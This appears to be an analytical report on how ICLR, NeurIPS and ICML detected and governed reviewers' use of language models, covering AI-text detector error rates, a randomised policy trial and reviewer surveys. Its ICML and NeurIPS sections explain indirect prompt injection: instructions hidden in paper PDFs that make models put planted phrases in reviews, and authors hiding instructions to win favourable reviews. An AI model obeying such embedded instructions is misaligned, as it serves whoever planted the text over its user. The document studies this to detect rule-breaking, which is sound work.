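In the most favourable evaluation of Pangram, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas compared four detectors on many kinds of human and machine-written text. Pangram made almost no errors in either direction, and it was the only detector that kept false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much machine text. The researchers declare no conflicts of interest. A limit of 0.5% may suit a publisher with a few hundred manuscripts, but among 60,000 reviews it would allow 300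 false accusations. Chicago Booth reports that the researchers also recommend regular audits, because chatbots, humanizers and detectors keep changing.

The Authors Guild ran ten of its own articles from before ChatGPT through several detectors. Pangram scored all ten as 0% AI, while another detector, Sidekicker, classed every one as mostly AI-generated. Detectors vary widely, but ten articles are too few to establish that Pangram's error rate is low. A detector that wrongly flagged a fifth of all human articles would still class all ten as human about one time in nine.

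Neither test provides much evidence about mixed writing, where the ICLR count is weakest. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer describes dozens of trials in which he combined his own sentences with a chatbot's. Pangram always returned either 100% human or 100% AI. The trials were informal, but the way Pangram divides up a text may explain the result.

### The dispute over NeurIPS position papers

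By default, Pangram's standard detector splits a document into windows of 250 to 350 words. It estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text and flags the window if that probability is above 0.75. A document's score is the percentage of its windows that the detector flags, so a text that fits into one window can only score 0 or 100%.

In 2026 the NeurIPS track for position papers, which make arguments about the field, required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing. When the organisers checked the 969 submissions with Pangram, 28.2% scored 100%. They then tried smaller windows, in case a few machine-written sentences had been enough to flag a whole page of human text, and tested the settings on ten papers written by ChatGPT (NeurIPS, 2026).

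| Window size | Submissions scoring 90% or more | Submissions scoring 100% | Average score of ten ChatGPT papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words | 42.7% | 28.2% | 100% |
| About 100 words | 12.7% | 2.2% | 91% |

The smaller windows cut the share of submissions scoring at least 90% by more than two thirds. Some machine text also went undetected, as three of the ten ChatGPT papers scored below 90%. The organisers chose the smaller windows for their decisions because they preferred missing some AI use to accusing people wrongly.

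The organisers rejected 178 submissions without review and asked for proof that another 123 complied with the rule, such as earlier versions of the paper. A score of 90% or more was enough on its own for rejection, and a score of at least 80% but below 90% was enough for a request for proof. Below 90%, the organisers rejected a paper outright only if they had other evidence, such as a declaration by the authors that they had not used AI.

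PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* reports that one rejected researcher objected that Pangram was uncalibrated and ran it on papers by the track's chairs, which scored between 24% and 69%. The objection is hard to assess without knowing how the chairs wrote those papers or which window size the researcher used. None of the scores reached the 80% at which the organisers acted on the score alone. In the organisers' favour, 159 pre-ChatGPT papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on the social effects of computing, all scored below 50% with the default windows.

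Saha and colleagues point out that their 3% error rate for polished reviews does not apply to whole papers. If a polished paper had ten windows, each with an independent 3% chance of a false flag, at least five windows would be flagged in only about five papers per million. The real risk may be higher, because an author's style could affect all the windows at once. Reviews lack even this protection because the ones in their dataset averaged about 350 words and mostly fitted into one window, so a single error could misclassify the whole review.

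### What ICLR promised and what it did

ICLR had published its rules for 2026, including the duties of disclosure and responsibility, before the complaints began. It didn't expressly ban generated reviews, but warned that reviewers who had a model write one could break the code of ethics by submitting false claims or by revealing a confidential paper to the model. If authors hid instructions in their papers telling a model to write a positive review, ICLR would treat this as attempted collusion.

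On 19 November 2025, the day after Pangram's announcement, ICLR said it would enforce these rules by using detectors to pick out suspicious reviews and relying on area chairs and senior area chairs to identify the bad ones. Reviewers who had posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers rejected. ICLR asked authors who had received such reviews to send evidence confidentially, and promised a later post about the reviewers and papers it had acted against.

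Plagiarism Today points out that relying on authors to report machine-written reviews has a drawback, because authors have little reason to complain about a favorable one. The fully generated reviews also gave higher scores on average. Complaints are therefore likely to come mostly from authors who received negative reviews.

Someone then exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. After reports of threats and attempted collusion, ICLR froze the discussion, restored the scores from before the authors' replies and assigned new area chairs to the papers. Authors could no longer persuade a reviewer to correct a mistaken criticism, whether a person or a chatbot had written it. The new area chairs had to estimate how each discussion would have ended.

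In its retrospective, ICLR reports that it ran two detectors on all 76,139 reviews, submitted by 18,054 reviewers. It told area chairs which reviews both detectors had classed as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs could take this into account when marking reviews as low quality, much as they would if a review was too short. ICLR said it would remove reviewers from its pool if their reviews were repeatedly marked as low quality.

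Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false accusations, but it's hard to tell by how much. ICLR did not name the detectors. If they had the error rates that Saha and colleagues found for Pangram and GPTZero, and their errors were independent, both would flag about 0.1% of polished reviews. If they tended to misclassify the same reviews, the rate could be as high as 3%.

The organisers judged reviews by their quality because they did not want to punish reviewers who had used a model for the writing but reached reasonable judgments. This protects people who polished their text, but it also means that someone could secretly delegate a whole review and face no consequences if the result was good enough. The retrospective doesn't give the number of reviews that both detectors flagged, the number of reviewers marked for removal, or the number whose own papers ICLR rejected because of the reviews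 they wrote, so readers can't use it to check Pangram's figure.

ICLR was stricter with authors who cited publications that did not exist. It searched for these references automatically, had at least three people check each flagged paper, and rejected every paper with a confirmed case. Checkers can look for a cited publication in a database, but they have no comparable way to establish whether a reviewer's opinion came from a model.

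### The rules for ICLR 2027

For the next conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* still permits limited use, but anyone who has a model write or edit part of a review must also submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the model. If they polished the text over several rounds, they must include what they typed in each round. Authors don't see this material, but senior area chairs and the programme chairs may use it to check the review.

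This partly solves the problem that Saha and colleagues identified. If a detector flags a polished review, the organisers can compare it with the original to see whether the model changed only the wording or added new criticisms. ICLR treats a substantial mismatch, or an "original" written with AI, as misrepresentation and may reject all of the reviewer's own papers.

The comparison works only for reviewers who admit using a model. Those who say nothing have no original on file, so the organisers again have to rely on detectors or obvious mistakes. Honest reviewers also take on extra work, and ICLR suggests they skip the model and submit their own text.

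Checking these records may be difficult at the conference's new size. In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) gives an unofficial figure of 60,000 submissions to ICLR 2027, about three times the 19,525 valid submissions of the year before. At four reviews per paper, that would be about 240,000 reviews. If reviewers declared model editing in a quarter of them, ICLR would have 60,000 pairs of texts to compare.

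## ICML 2026: catching reviewers with instructions hidden in papers

In March 2026, ICML rejected 497 papers because reviewers with a stake in them had used a language model after agreeing not to. The organisers caught these reviewers with text hidden in the papers they were reviewing, which instructed language models to put chosen phrases into the review. Because the method doesn't rely on writing style, a reviewer who happens to write like a chatbot is no more likely to be flagged than anyone else. However, it finds only some of the people who used a model.

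### Two rules

ICML completely banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that some senior researchers complained to the 2026 organisers that such a ban was unrealistic, while others stressed the damage done when reviewers delegate their work. The organisers ran two anonymous surveys of past reviewers; 150 of the 1,100 people invited answered one, and 74 of 500 answered the other.

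In the second survey, about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a ban when reviewing, and about 30% strongly preferred a permissive rule. About half would insist on a ban for reviews of their own papers. With 74 answers, each figure could be off by about 11 percentage points through chance alone, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The organisers concluded that any single rule would alienate a large group, so they adopted two rules.

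The conservative rule forbade reviewers from using language models at any stage, except inadvertently through tools such as web search and spell checkers.

Under the permissive rule, reviewers could give the paper to a model to help them understand it, find related work and polish their own text. They could not delegate the judgment to the model, which also ruled out asking it for a summary or for questions to put to the authors. ICML required them to use a service that did not train on what they uploaded. Under both rules, reviewers had to read the whole main text and were responsible for everything in their reviews.

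The organisers hesitated over whether to let reviewers polish their reviews with a language model. About 70% of survey respondents said they were likely to use a model for this, and about 40% said a ban on writing help would hamper them. But allowing it would make detectors much less useful for enforcing the rule. Agarwal and colleagues accepted this drawback and admitted that they could not realistically enforce parts of the permissive rule, such as the privacy condition.

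### Who worked under which rule

Authors could require the conservative rule for their paper or allow either. According to Kim and colleagues, authors required it for 29.4% of the 23,918 papers in the main track, well below the half that the survey had suggested. Of the 16,824 reviewers ICML asked, 16.2% preferred the conservative rule, 33.9% preferred the permissive one and 49.9% were happy with either.

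ICML's published policy allowed the organisers to assign the conservative rule to reviewers who preferred the permissive one, but they did not need to and never did. Area chairs invited another 486 reviewers after reviewing had begun, all of whom had to follow the conservative rule.

Reviewers wrote roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative rule and 34,000 under the permissive one, so the ban covered about three fifths of them. Only a sixth of reviewers had preferred the ban, so most of those who accepted either rule evidently ended up under it.

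Their consent was not always entirely free, because any reviewer who was also an author of a paper that required the conservative rule had to be willing to follow it. A reviewer who liked using a chatbot might therefore have accepted the ban because a co-author insisted on it for their joint paper. The organisers report that survey respondents thought this requirement fair, since it stopped people from demanding human reviews while delegating the reviews they owed others.

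### From a hidden instruction to a flagged review

The organisers adapted a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). The method relies on a weakness of language models called indirect prompt injection. A model receives the user's request and any attached document as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction in the document as if the user had typed it.

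Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe ICML's version in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. It worked as follows:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. They drew two phrases at random for each paper.
3. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF file telling a language model to include both phrases in its review. A person reading the page would not normally see the instruction, but a model would read it along with the rest of the file.
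4. If a reviewer gave the file to a model and copied its answer into the review form, the phrases usually came too.
5. Software searched each review for the two phrases that belonged to that paper.
6. A person read every review in which both phrases appeared, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden instruction.

ICML calls the planted phrases a watermark. A match is strong evidence that a model read the paper and that some of its output reached the review. It doesn't show how much the model contributed, since the reviewer may have asked for a complete review or may have attached the paper while asking for help with a paragraph. The conservative rule forbade both, so the organisers did not have to tell them apart.

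### The odds of a false accusation

A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion pairs (170,000 × 169,999 / 2), so the chance that the organisers drew a given pair for a paper was about one in 14.4 billion.

The chance of a false accusation is higher than that. A human reviewer may use several dictionary phrases by coincidence, and each additional phrase creates more pairs that could match. The organisers also checked tens of thousands of reviews, so even a tiny risk per review could lead to false accusations.

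Rao and colleagues deal with both problems by calculating the chance of a coincidental match. Suppose the organisers choose the planted text at random from *N* equally likely candidates, without regard to what the reviewer writes. If a human review happens to contain *m* of those candidates, the chance that it contains the planted one is *m*/*N*, whatever the reviewer's style.

The chance of wrongly flagging at least one review in the whole collection, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate, is at most the sum of these separate chances. That sum is the total number of candidates found in all the reviews, divided by *N*. If it is above the organisers' limit, they leave some reviews or candidates out of the test until it is low enough. They must do this before looking up which phrases belong to which paper.

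At ICML the candidates were pairs of phrases. A review that contains eight dictionary phrases contains 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If each of the 53,000 reviews under the conservative rule contained eight, the sum of the chances would be 28 × 53,000 / 14.4 billion, or about 0.0001. This matches the figure that the organisers announced on 26 March, a one in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review. They didn't give their working, so the eight phrases only illustrate how such a figure can arise. The limit holds even though all the reviewers of a paper had the same pair, because adding the chances doesn't require the errors to be independent.

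Even an excellent AI-text detector that wrongly flagged only one human review in 10,000 would be expected to wrongly flag about five in a set of 53,000. With the planted phrases, the chance of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole set is one in 10,000.

Rao and colleagues tested the statistics on 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, which predate ChatGPT and contain no planted text. They compared three kinds of text that organisers could plant. In the table, the expected number of false flags is the average number of candidates that appear in a review, times 10,022, divided by the total number of candidates. The last column gives the share of 100 added machine-written reviews that the test caught with the risk of even one false accusation limited to 1%.

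| Planted text | Number of candidates | Average found in a human review | Expected false flags | Machine-written reviews caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation (surname and year) | 109,989 | 0.032 | 0.003 | 100% |
| Opening words of the review | 1,200 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 4.564 | 46 | 0% |

Technical terms failed because nearly every human review contained some of them. The opening words failed because there were only 1,200 candidates. A 1% limit therefore allowed only 12 matches in the test, and the 100 machine-written reviews already contained one each. ICML solved this problem by using pairs, which raised the number of candidates into the billions.

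The last column doesn't measure how often models follow the instruction, because all 100 added reviews contained the planted text. In a separate test with the most common way of hiding the instruction, several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic included the invented citation in 98.6% of their reviews on average. ICML's organisers tried newer models shortly before the submission deadline, and most followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

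The error rate covers only coincidental matches. An honest reviewer who noticed the hidden instruction and quoted it in a complaint could still be flagged, so the organisers also needed people to read the matches.

### What ICML found

The organisers flagged and deleted 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. They also removed 51 of these reviewers from the pool and deleted the rest of their reviews, because more than half of each person's reviews had been flagged.

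Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions. The organisers first announced that the rejected papers were linked to all 506 reviewers, but later corrected this.

Agarwal and colleagues put the flagged reviews at about 1% of the total, which includes reviews under the permissive rule. They make up 1.5% of the 53,000 reviews under the ban. The same search flagged nearly 1,000 reviews under the permissive rule, or 2.9% of them. The organisers took no action over these, since that rule allowed reviewers to give the paper to a model. Some reviewers probably went further and let the model write part of the review, but it's impossible to tell which ones from the phrases.

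The ban may not have halved the copying, because many reviewers chose their rule, and those who preferred the permissive one were presumably already more inclined to use a model. Only a comparison between reviewers whom ICML assigned to a rule at random could separate the effect of the rule from the effect of that choice.

Only 10% of the flagged reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged. If a reviewer copied all five of their reviews from a model that followed the instruction 80% of the time, independently for each review, the search would flag at least three of the five in 94% of cases. So most of the flagged reviewers probably copied only some of their reviews, and wrote the rest themselves or used the model less directly for them. This pattern fits a reviewer who fell behind near the deadline better than one who never meant to read any of the papers.

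### Why 1.5% is a minimum

The search misses a copied review if the model ignored the hidden instruction. If this happened with a fifth of the copied reviews, the true share would be 1.9%.

The larger gap is that the search misses most people who take only their opinions from a model. The planted phrases reach a review only if the reviewer gives a model the organisers' copy of the paper and keeps the model's wording. The organisers say the search may have found only "the most egregious and careless uses". Word of the hidden instructions also spread among reviewers soon after the reviewing period began.

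In a survey at the same conference, more than a fifth of the responding reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, which is consistent with a figure much higher than 1.5%. The 1.5% is best read as the share of reviews in which someone broke the ban and made little effort to hide it. It is a poor estimate of covert delegation as a whole, but it is a better basis for punishment than the higher estimates because each case rests on specific evidence about one review.

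### Trust between organisers and reviewers

The main objection concerns trust. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, an essay critical of conference reviewing, calls the search a "sting operation". It argues that peer review at this scale had already lost its meaning, and that each new control makes reviewing more onerous, which gives people another reason to hand it to a model. It also predicts that reviewers will learn to look for hidden instructions before using a chatbot. If they do, later searches will catch fewer people even if delegation stays as common.

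The organisers were concerned about authors who had required the conservative rule and been promised reviews without language models. A reviewer who broke the rule broke that promise. Reviewers knew the rule, and ICML's policy warned that they could lose their own submissions for breaking it. The organisers had also said in December 2025 that they would use automated tools to look for violations, though they had not announced this particular check.

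Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, told the neuroscience news site The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" and that people were tired of reviewers who pasted in machine-written text without any effort (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). Shah co-wrote the method paper and led the search, so he is not a neutral witness, and he was relying on messages he received, not a survey. Some flagged reviewers wrote to the organisers to admit the violation and accept the consequences, which is modest further evidence that the search found real cases.

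### Punishing co-authors

Rejecting a paper affects everyone who wrote it. A doctoral student could have their main submission of the year rejected because a more senior co-author pasted a chatbot's answer into a review of someone else's work.

ICML had threatened to reject a negligent reviewer's own papers. Agarwal and colleagues also warned that for some abuses, such as authors planting hidden instructions in a paper, ICML might reject every paper by anyone who co-wrote it, including those who didn't know about the abuse.

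There is a case for a penalty that also affects the reviewer's colleagues. Each submission depended on a reciprocal reviewer to repay the work others would do on it, and the authors had nominated that person themselves. The penalty also gives authors a reason to choose someone reliable.

But co-authors had little chance to prevent a violation. Only reviewers could see which rule applied to them, and co-authors could not properly supervise the work because reviews are confidential. The penalty also did not depend on how serious the violation was. A reciprocal reviewer lost a submission whether one or five of their reviews were flagged. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions, whereas ICLR had judged suspicious reviews by their quality.

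The search also disrupted the conference for people who had done nothing wrong. Area chairs had to replace deleted reviews at short notice. Other reviewers had already reviewed papers that ICML then rejected. The organisers also warned that reviewers whose own papers had been rejected might stop responding.

### NeurIPS repeats the method

NeurIPS 2026 also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, and Shah says he shared ICML's method with the NeurIPS organisers. The Transmitter reports that the NeurIPS rules banned reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots but let them use chatbots for background research. The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook is stricter. It forbids reviewers to use any language model except on papers where the conference specifically allows it, and even then they may use only the model the conference provides.

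The handbook gives confidentiality as one reason, because authors submit unpublished work on the understanding that it won't spread beyond the people who handle it. It also allows the conference, as a last resort, to reject papers by "grossly negligent" reviewers, for example if they submit placeholder reviews and don't improve them.

The hidden text caused trouble for some innocent authors. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover with eight NeurIPS papers to review, found an instruction in the first and assumed its authors had planted it to manipulate the review. He initially rejected the paper, and withdrew the complaint only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading an online discussion among other reviewers.

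His mistake was understandable, because some authors had already used the same technique to try to get favourable reviews, which NeurIPS strictly prohibits. A reviewer who finds such an instruction can't easily tell whether an author or an organiser wrote it. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it replied to every reviewer who reported the text and asked them not to penalise the paper. But a reviewer who noticed the text and didn't report it could still have lowered the paper's score.

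Auer also objected to the principle, writing that "a trap that presumes bad faith" damages the relationship reviewing depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden instructions a "poor mechanism" that might remove some bad reviews without solving the larger problems of peer review. In her view, reviewers get too much blame because their failures are the easiest to see.

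Atito said she had found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in her own submission. If that means the phrases were identical, ICML's guarantee against false accusations would not apply to NeurIPS, because it depends on drawing phrases at random from a very large set. Many people might also write one of the phrases The Transmitter quotes, "The claims of the paper", without help. NeurIPS may have varied other phrases or used further checks, but its organisers declined to give details, saying that disclosing them would make the method less effective.

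As of early October 2026, NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many reviews it flagged or whether it punished any reviewers.

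## ICML 2026: a randomised trial of two rules and an anonymous survey

ICML's planted phrases exposed reviewers who copied a chatbot's answer, but they could not show whether the ban made any difference to the papers. Kim and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning one of two rules to some of the conference's papers and reviewers. Decisions and scores were almost the same under both rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, more than a fifth of respondents under the ban said they had used a language model.

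The researchers ran the trial with the conference organisers, and some of the researchers had helped write the rules or search for the planted phrases. They were therefore partly evaluating their own policy, although the results weren't favourable to it.

### Two lotteries

The first lottery covered 16,877 main-track papers whose authors had accepted either rule. The team randomly switched a tenth of them (1,686) to the conservative rule, which banned language models, and left the other 15,191 under the permissive rule, which allowed limited help.

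Only reviewers under the ban could review a switched paper, but the other papers could get reviewers under either rule. The published totals imply that about two fifths of the reviews of the other papers also came from people under the ban, so the two groups of papers were more alike than their labels suggest. Switching a paper also changed who reviewed it, because ICML never imposed the ban on anyone who preferred the permissive rule. The groups' results could therefore differ because of the rule or because of who the reviewers were.

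The second lottery, among reviewers, avoids this problem. It covered reviewers who had said they would accept either rule and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. The team assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive rule, then compared reviews of the same paper for the 940 papers with at least one review from each group. Differences in paper quality or reviewers' habits should therefore not favour either group. But this lottery left out everyone with a preference, including the third of reviewers who wanted to use a model and might have used it most.

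### Scores, decisions and length

ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers the team had switched to the ban and 26.5% of those left under the permissive rule. The two groups' average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on the six-point scale. The table shows the differences in both comparisons, with 95% intervals in brackets. A positive number means the figure was higher under the permissive rule.

| Outcome | Between groups of papers | Between reviewers of the same paper |
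|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | −0.5 percentage points (−2.7 to 1.7) | Does not apply |
| Score, from 1 to 6 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.05) | 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.01) | 0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
| Length in characters | 250 (204 to 296) | 199 (44 to 354) |
| Area chair's rating of the review | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.12) | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |

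Kim and colleagues published all of these intervals except the first three in the middle column, which can be calculated from the averages, standard deviations and group sizes they reported.

Reviews were slightly longer under the permissive rule in both comparisons. The extra 250 characters are about two sentences, or 7% of a typical review.

Area chairs could rate each review from 0 to 6, and some were more generous than others. The team therefore converted each rating into the number of standard deviations it lay above or below that area chair's average, with a maximum of 2.5 either way. A difference of 0.08 on this scale is very small.

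It is unclear whether the permissive rule improved the ratings. The comparison of papers showed a small benefit, and the comparison of reviewers showed none. Differences between the reviewers may explain the benefit in the first comparison. But the second comparison had ratings from both groups for only 560 papers, and its wide interval includes 0.08, so the two results don't contradict each other.

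### Longer reviews and better ratings

Area chairs may also have rewarded length for its own sake. Across the papers in the trial, an extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 points higher. At that rate, the extra 250 characters under the permissive rule would account for 0.05 of the 0.08-point difference. When the team adjusted for length, the difference halved to 0.04.

Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which Goldberg and colleagues lengthened reviews without adding useful information, and evaluators rated the longer versions higher. Language models are good at this kind of padding. A long review may still deserve its higher rating, since a careful reviewer has more to report.

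The instructions on ICML's rating form had the opposite effect, because area chairs were supposed to give a 0, the lowest rating, to a review that appeared to be fully machine-generated. An area chair who suspected that a chatbot wrote a review would mark it down even if its criticisms were correct. The ratings therefore reflect a review's length and guesses about who wrote it, as well as its usefulness.

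Nobody in the trial checked whether the criticisms were right. One way to check is to plant a mistake in a paper and count how many reviewers find it. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier conference experiment that did this, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified the planted flaw. When reviewers find so few errors, a rule could make them better or worse at finding them and the area chairs might never notice.

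### What the trial can rule out

At ICML 2026, the choice between the two rules had little effect on a paper's average score, and any effect on its chance of acceptance was probably below three percentage points.

The trial is much weaker evidence about what happens when a reviewer uses a model, because it compared rules and many people broke theirs. To measure how much behaviour differed, the team ran 500 reviews from each group in the second lottery through Pangram, the detector used for the ICLR 2026 count. Pangram classed 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written (95% interval 43.8 to 52.6%), compared with 35.4% of those under the permissive rule (31.2 to 39.6%). By this measure, the difference in rules changed about 13 reviews in every 100.

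If using a model raised the score in each of those 13 reviews by 0.2 points and the other 87 stayed the same, the average score would rise by 0.13 × 0.2, or about 0.03 points. That is too small to distinguish from chance in this trial. Even a rise of half a point in each of the 13 would raise the average by only 0.065, which is still inside the published interval. So we can't determine from the trial whether models caused the gaps of 0.14 and 0.24 points between model-assisted and human reviews at ICLR, which uses a wider scale.

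The survey suggests a much larger change in behaviour, with 22.5% of respondents under the ban and 91.5% of those under the permissive rule reporting that they used a model. If the lottery changed use by that much, the trial would rule out an average effect of more than about a tenth of a point per user. But this average would cover every kind of use, including looking up a technical term, which is unlikely to change a score.

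The average score can also stay the same while individual papers' scores change. If models made reviewers kinder to weak papers and harsher to strong ones, these effects might cancel out. To check for this, the team compared the distribution of paper scores under the two rules and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.34). However, a good paper and a mediocre one could swap scores without changing the distribution. The researchers would need an independent measure of paper quality to detect that.

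### What reviewers admitted

The survey was open from 5 to 19 July 2026, around the time of the conference and two months after the decisions. It was anonymous and unpaid, and the organisers sent it to all reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs except those caught breaking the ban. About 7.5% of the people who had worked on the reviews gave valid responses. Of these 1,486 respondents, 1,311 were reviewers.

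About half of the reviewers (50.5%) had used a language model at some point in the process. Of the 732 who said they were under the ban, 165 (22.5%) had used one. Of the 425 who said they were under the permissive rule, 155 (36.5%) reported at least one use that the rule explicitly forbade.

These are the less innocent uses that reviewers under the permissive rule reported:

| Use | Share of reviewers | Status under the permissive rule |
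|---|---|---|
| Checking technical correctness | 40.7% | Not covered |
| Brainstorming feedback, questions or edge cases | 24.2% | Forbidden |
| Expanding notes into full text | 22.8% | Not covered |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | 16.2% | Forbidden |
| Understanding or answering the authors' reply | 15.3% | Not covered |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | 14.8% | Forbidden |

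The last row is the clearest case of delegated judgment, because the conference asks reviewers to assess a paper's strengths and weaknesses. About one in seven reviewers admitted to it. Brainstorming is more ambiguous. A reviewer who asks a model for ten possible objections and rejects nine has still done some of the judging, but the model chose which ten the reviewer considered.

Checking correctness was the most common of these uses, and the rule did not mention it. Two reviewers could tick the same box in the survey after using a model very differently. One might confirm a mistake the model found in a proof, which gives the authors a better review, while the other might stop checking because the model found nothing, which leaves the judgment to the model.

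Respondents were probably more conscientious than the average reviewer. ICML gave its Gold award to the best 25% of reviewers, but 41% of those who answered the survey's question about awards had received it. When Kim and colleagues weighted the responses to match each award group's share of all reviewers, the two figures changed only slightly, to 23.3% and 35.9%. This corrects only for awards, and people who felt guilty may have ignored the survey whatever award they had.

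Some respondents may also have avoided the question about their rule. 124 reviewers said they were unsure which rule had applied to them, and another 30 gave no answer. Judging from the published figures, about 108 of these 154 had used a model, a much higher share than among reviewers overall. Some had doubtless forgotten their rule, as Kim and colleagues suggest, but someone who broke the ban could also claim to be unsure to avoid admitting it. If all 108 had been under the ban, the share of model users in that group would be about a third.

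### Reasons for breaking the rules

The survey asked whether people felt that any of their own LLM use, in this or any other round of reviewing, might have been inappropriate. Among the 527 who answered, those with doubts commonly cited workload, time pressure or unclear limits. One explained that the load had made them "rely more heavily on LLM assistance than intended".

Uncertainty is a more convincing explanation under the permissive rule, which was meant to separate understanding a paper from assessing it, than under the ban, which left little room for doubt. Kim and colleagues did not report the reasons separately for the two groups. They disclosed that they used language models to help sort the written answers into themes.

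The ban did restrain many people. Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used a model, 61.7% mentioned the rules. About a fifth distrusted the models' ability to review, a similar share wanted to protect their judgment or sense of responsibility, and 12.2% saw no need for a model. People could give more than one reason, so some of those who cited the rules would have avoided models anyway.

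People outside academia also break such rules. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 employees in which roughly half reported using AI against their organisation's policy, and more than half said they had hidden their use of AI and passed off its output as their own work.

### Checking the model's output

Of the 656 reviewers who used a model and answered the question, 83.7% said they had read and verified its output "very carefully" or "extremely carefully". When asked about their reviews, 82.6% said they stood behind every substantive claim, while the remaining 17.4% were hesitant about at least some claims.

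People can easily overrate their own care, and nobody observed these reviewers at work. Careful checking also takes time, yet 76.3% of users said the model had saved them time. Both answers can be true if the model mainly polished text, which takes little checking. They are harder to reconcile if a reviewer had the model assess a proof.

In the survey, 76.2% of the reviewers who used a model said it improved their reviews, and 57.2% said it made them more confident in their evaluations. In the trial, the permissive rule left the confidence scores unchanged and improved the area chairs' ratings slightly or not at all. The trial may have missed a real benefit, for the same reasons it could have missed an effect on scores. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers' confidence was unrelated to the quality of their reviews, so the self-assessments are poor evidence of improvement.

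Opinions on ownership were more mixed. Most users (68.6%) reported no change in how strongly they felt that the review was their own, while 20.3% felt it more strongly and 11.1% less. A reviewer who rereads the paper and agrees with a criticism suggested by a model can sincerely consider that criticism their own. The review would then contain a considered opinion, though not one reached independently.

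### Area chairs used models too

ICML had two detailed rules for reviewers but gave area chairs no specific guidance. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 75 (46.9%) said they had used a language model in that role. Even if the respondents were typical of all area chairs, there were so few that the true share could be anywhere from about 39% to 55%. Sharma and colleagues classed a similar share (49%) of area chairs' recommendations at ICLR 2025 as model-assisted, but they counted recommendations rather than area chairs.

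Of the 72 who described what they did, 47.2% had used a model to polish their writing and 45.8% had used one to combine the views of several reviewers. Far fewer had used one to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses (8.3%) or to draft part of their recommendation (5.6%).

Summarising reviews is a large part of an area chair's judgment. When three reviewers like a paper and a fourth claims that its main proof is wrong, the area chair has to decide whether the fourth is right. A summary that lists this claim as one of several "concerns" may lead the area chair to give it too little weight. The survey had no question about whether area chairs also read the full reviews.

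Although this use broke no rule, it was as hard for authors to detect as a reviewer's covert delegation. Authors who insisted on the conservative rule could be sure that ICML had forbidden their reviewers to use a model, but the recommendation that combined those reviews might still have come partly from ChatGPT.

### Three measurements of the same ban

ICML 2026 is unusual because researchers used three methods to measure reviewers' use of language models under the same ban. They also applied all three to reviewers under the permissive rule, who had much less to hide.

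| Method | What it counts | Under the ban | Under the permissive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | Reviews that contain both planted phrases | About 1.5% | About 2.9% |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who say they used a model for anything | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Pangram | Reviews not classed as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The Pangram figures come from the reviewers in the second lottery. For a sample of reviews of all papers under the ban, including those whose authors had demanded the ban, the figure was 47.8%.

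Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from counting reviews in one and reviewers in the other. Someone who copied one of their five reviews has only a fifth of their reviews flagged but counts fully as a flagged reviewer. The 506 people caught by the phrases in their reviews made up about 4.6% of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban. The survey left them out, and adding them back would raise its figure from 22.5% to about 26%.

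Most of the remaining gap comes from how reviewers used the models. The planted phrases reveal only copied output, so they miss anyone who pastes in a finished review and asks for better English, or who asks what a theorem means and writes the review by hand. Both would count as users if they answered the survey honestly, and such mild uses were the ones reviewers reported most often.

The gap between the survey and Pangram is more puzzling. Many people use a model for only some of their reviews, and using one as a reading aid leaves no trace in the text, so the share of reviews that look machine-written should be lower than the share of reviewers who used a model. This held under the permissive rule, where Pangram flagged 64.6% of reviews and 91.5% of survey respondents reported using a model, but under the ban Pangram's figure was higher than the survey's.

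Detector errors could explain this only if they were very common. If 22.5% of the reviews under the ban contained model text and Pangram caught all of them, it would have to wrongly flag about 38% of the others to reach 51.8%. In the company's own test, Pangram wrongly flagged about 0.1% of ICLR reviews from 2022. A rise to 38% is hard to believe, even if writing habits have changed since then.

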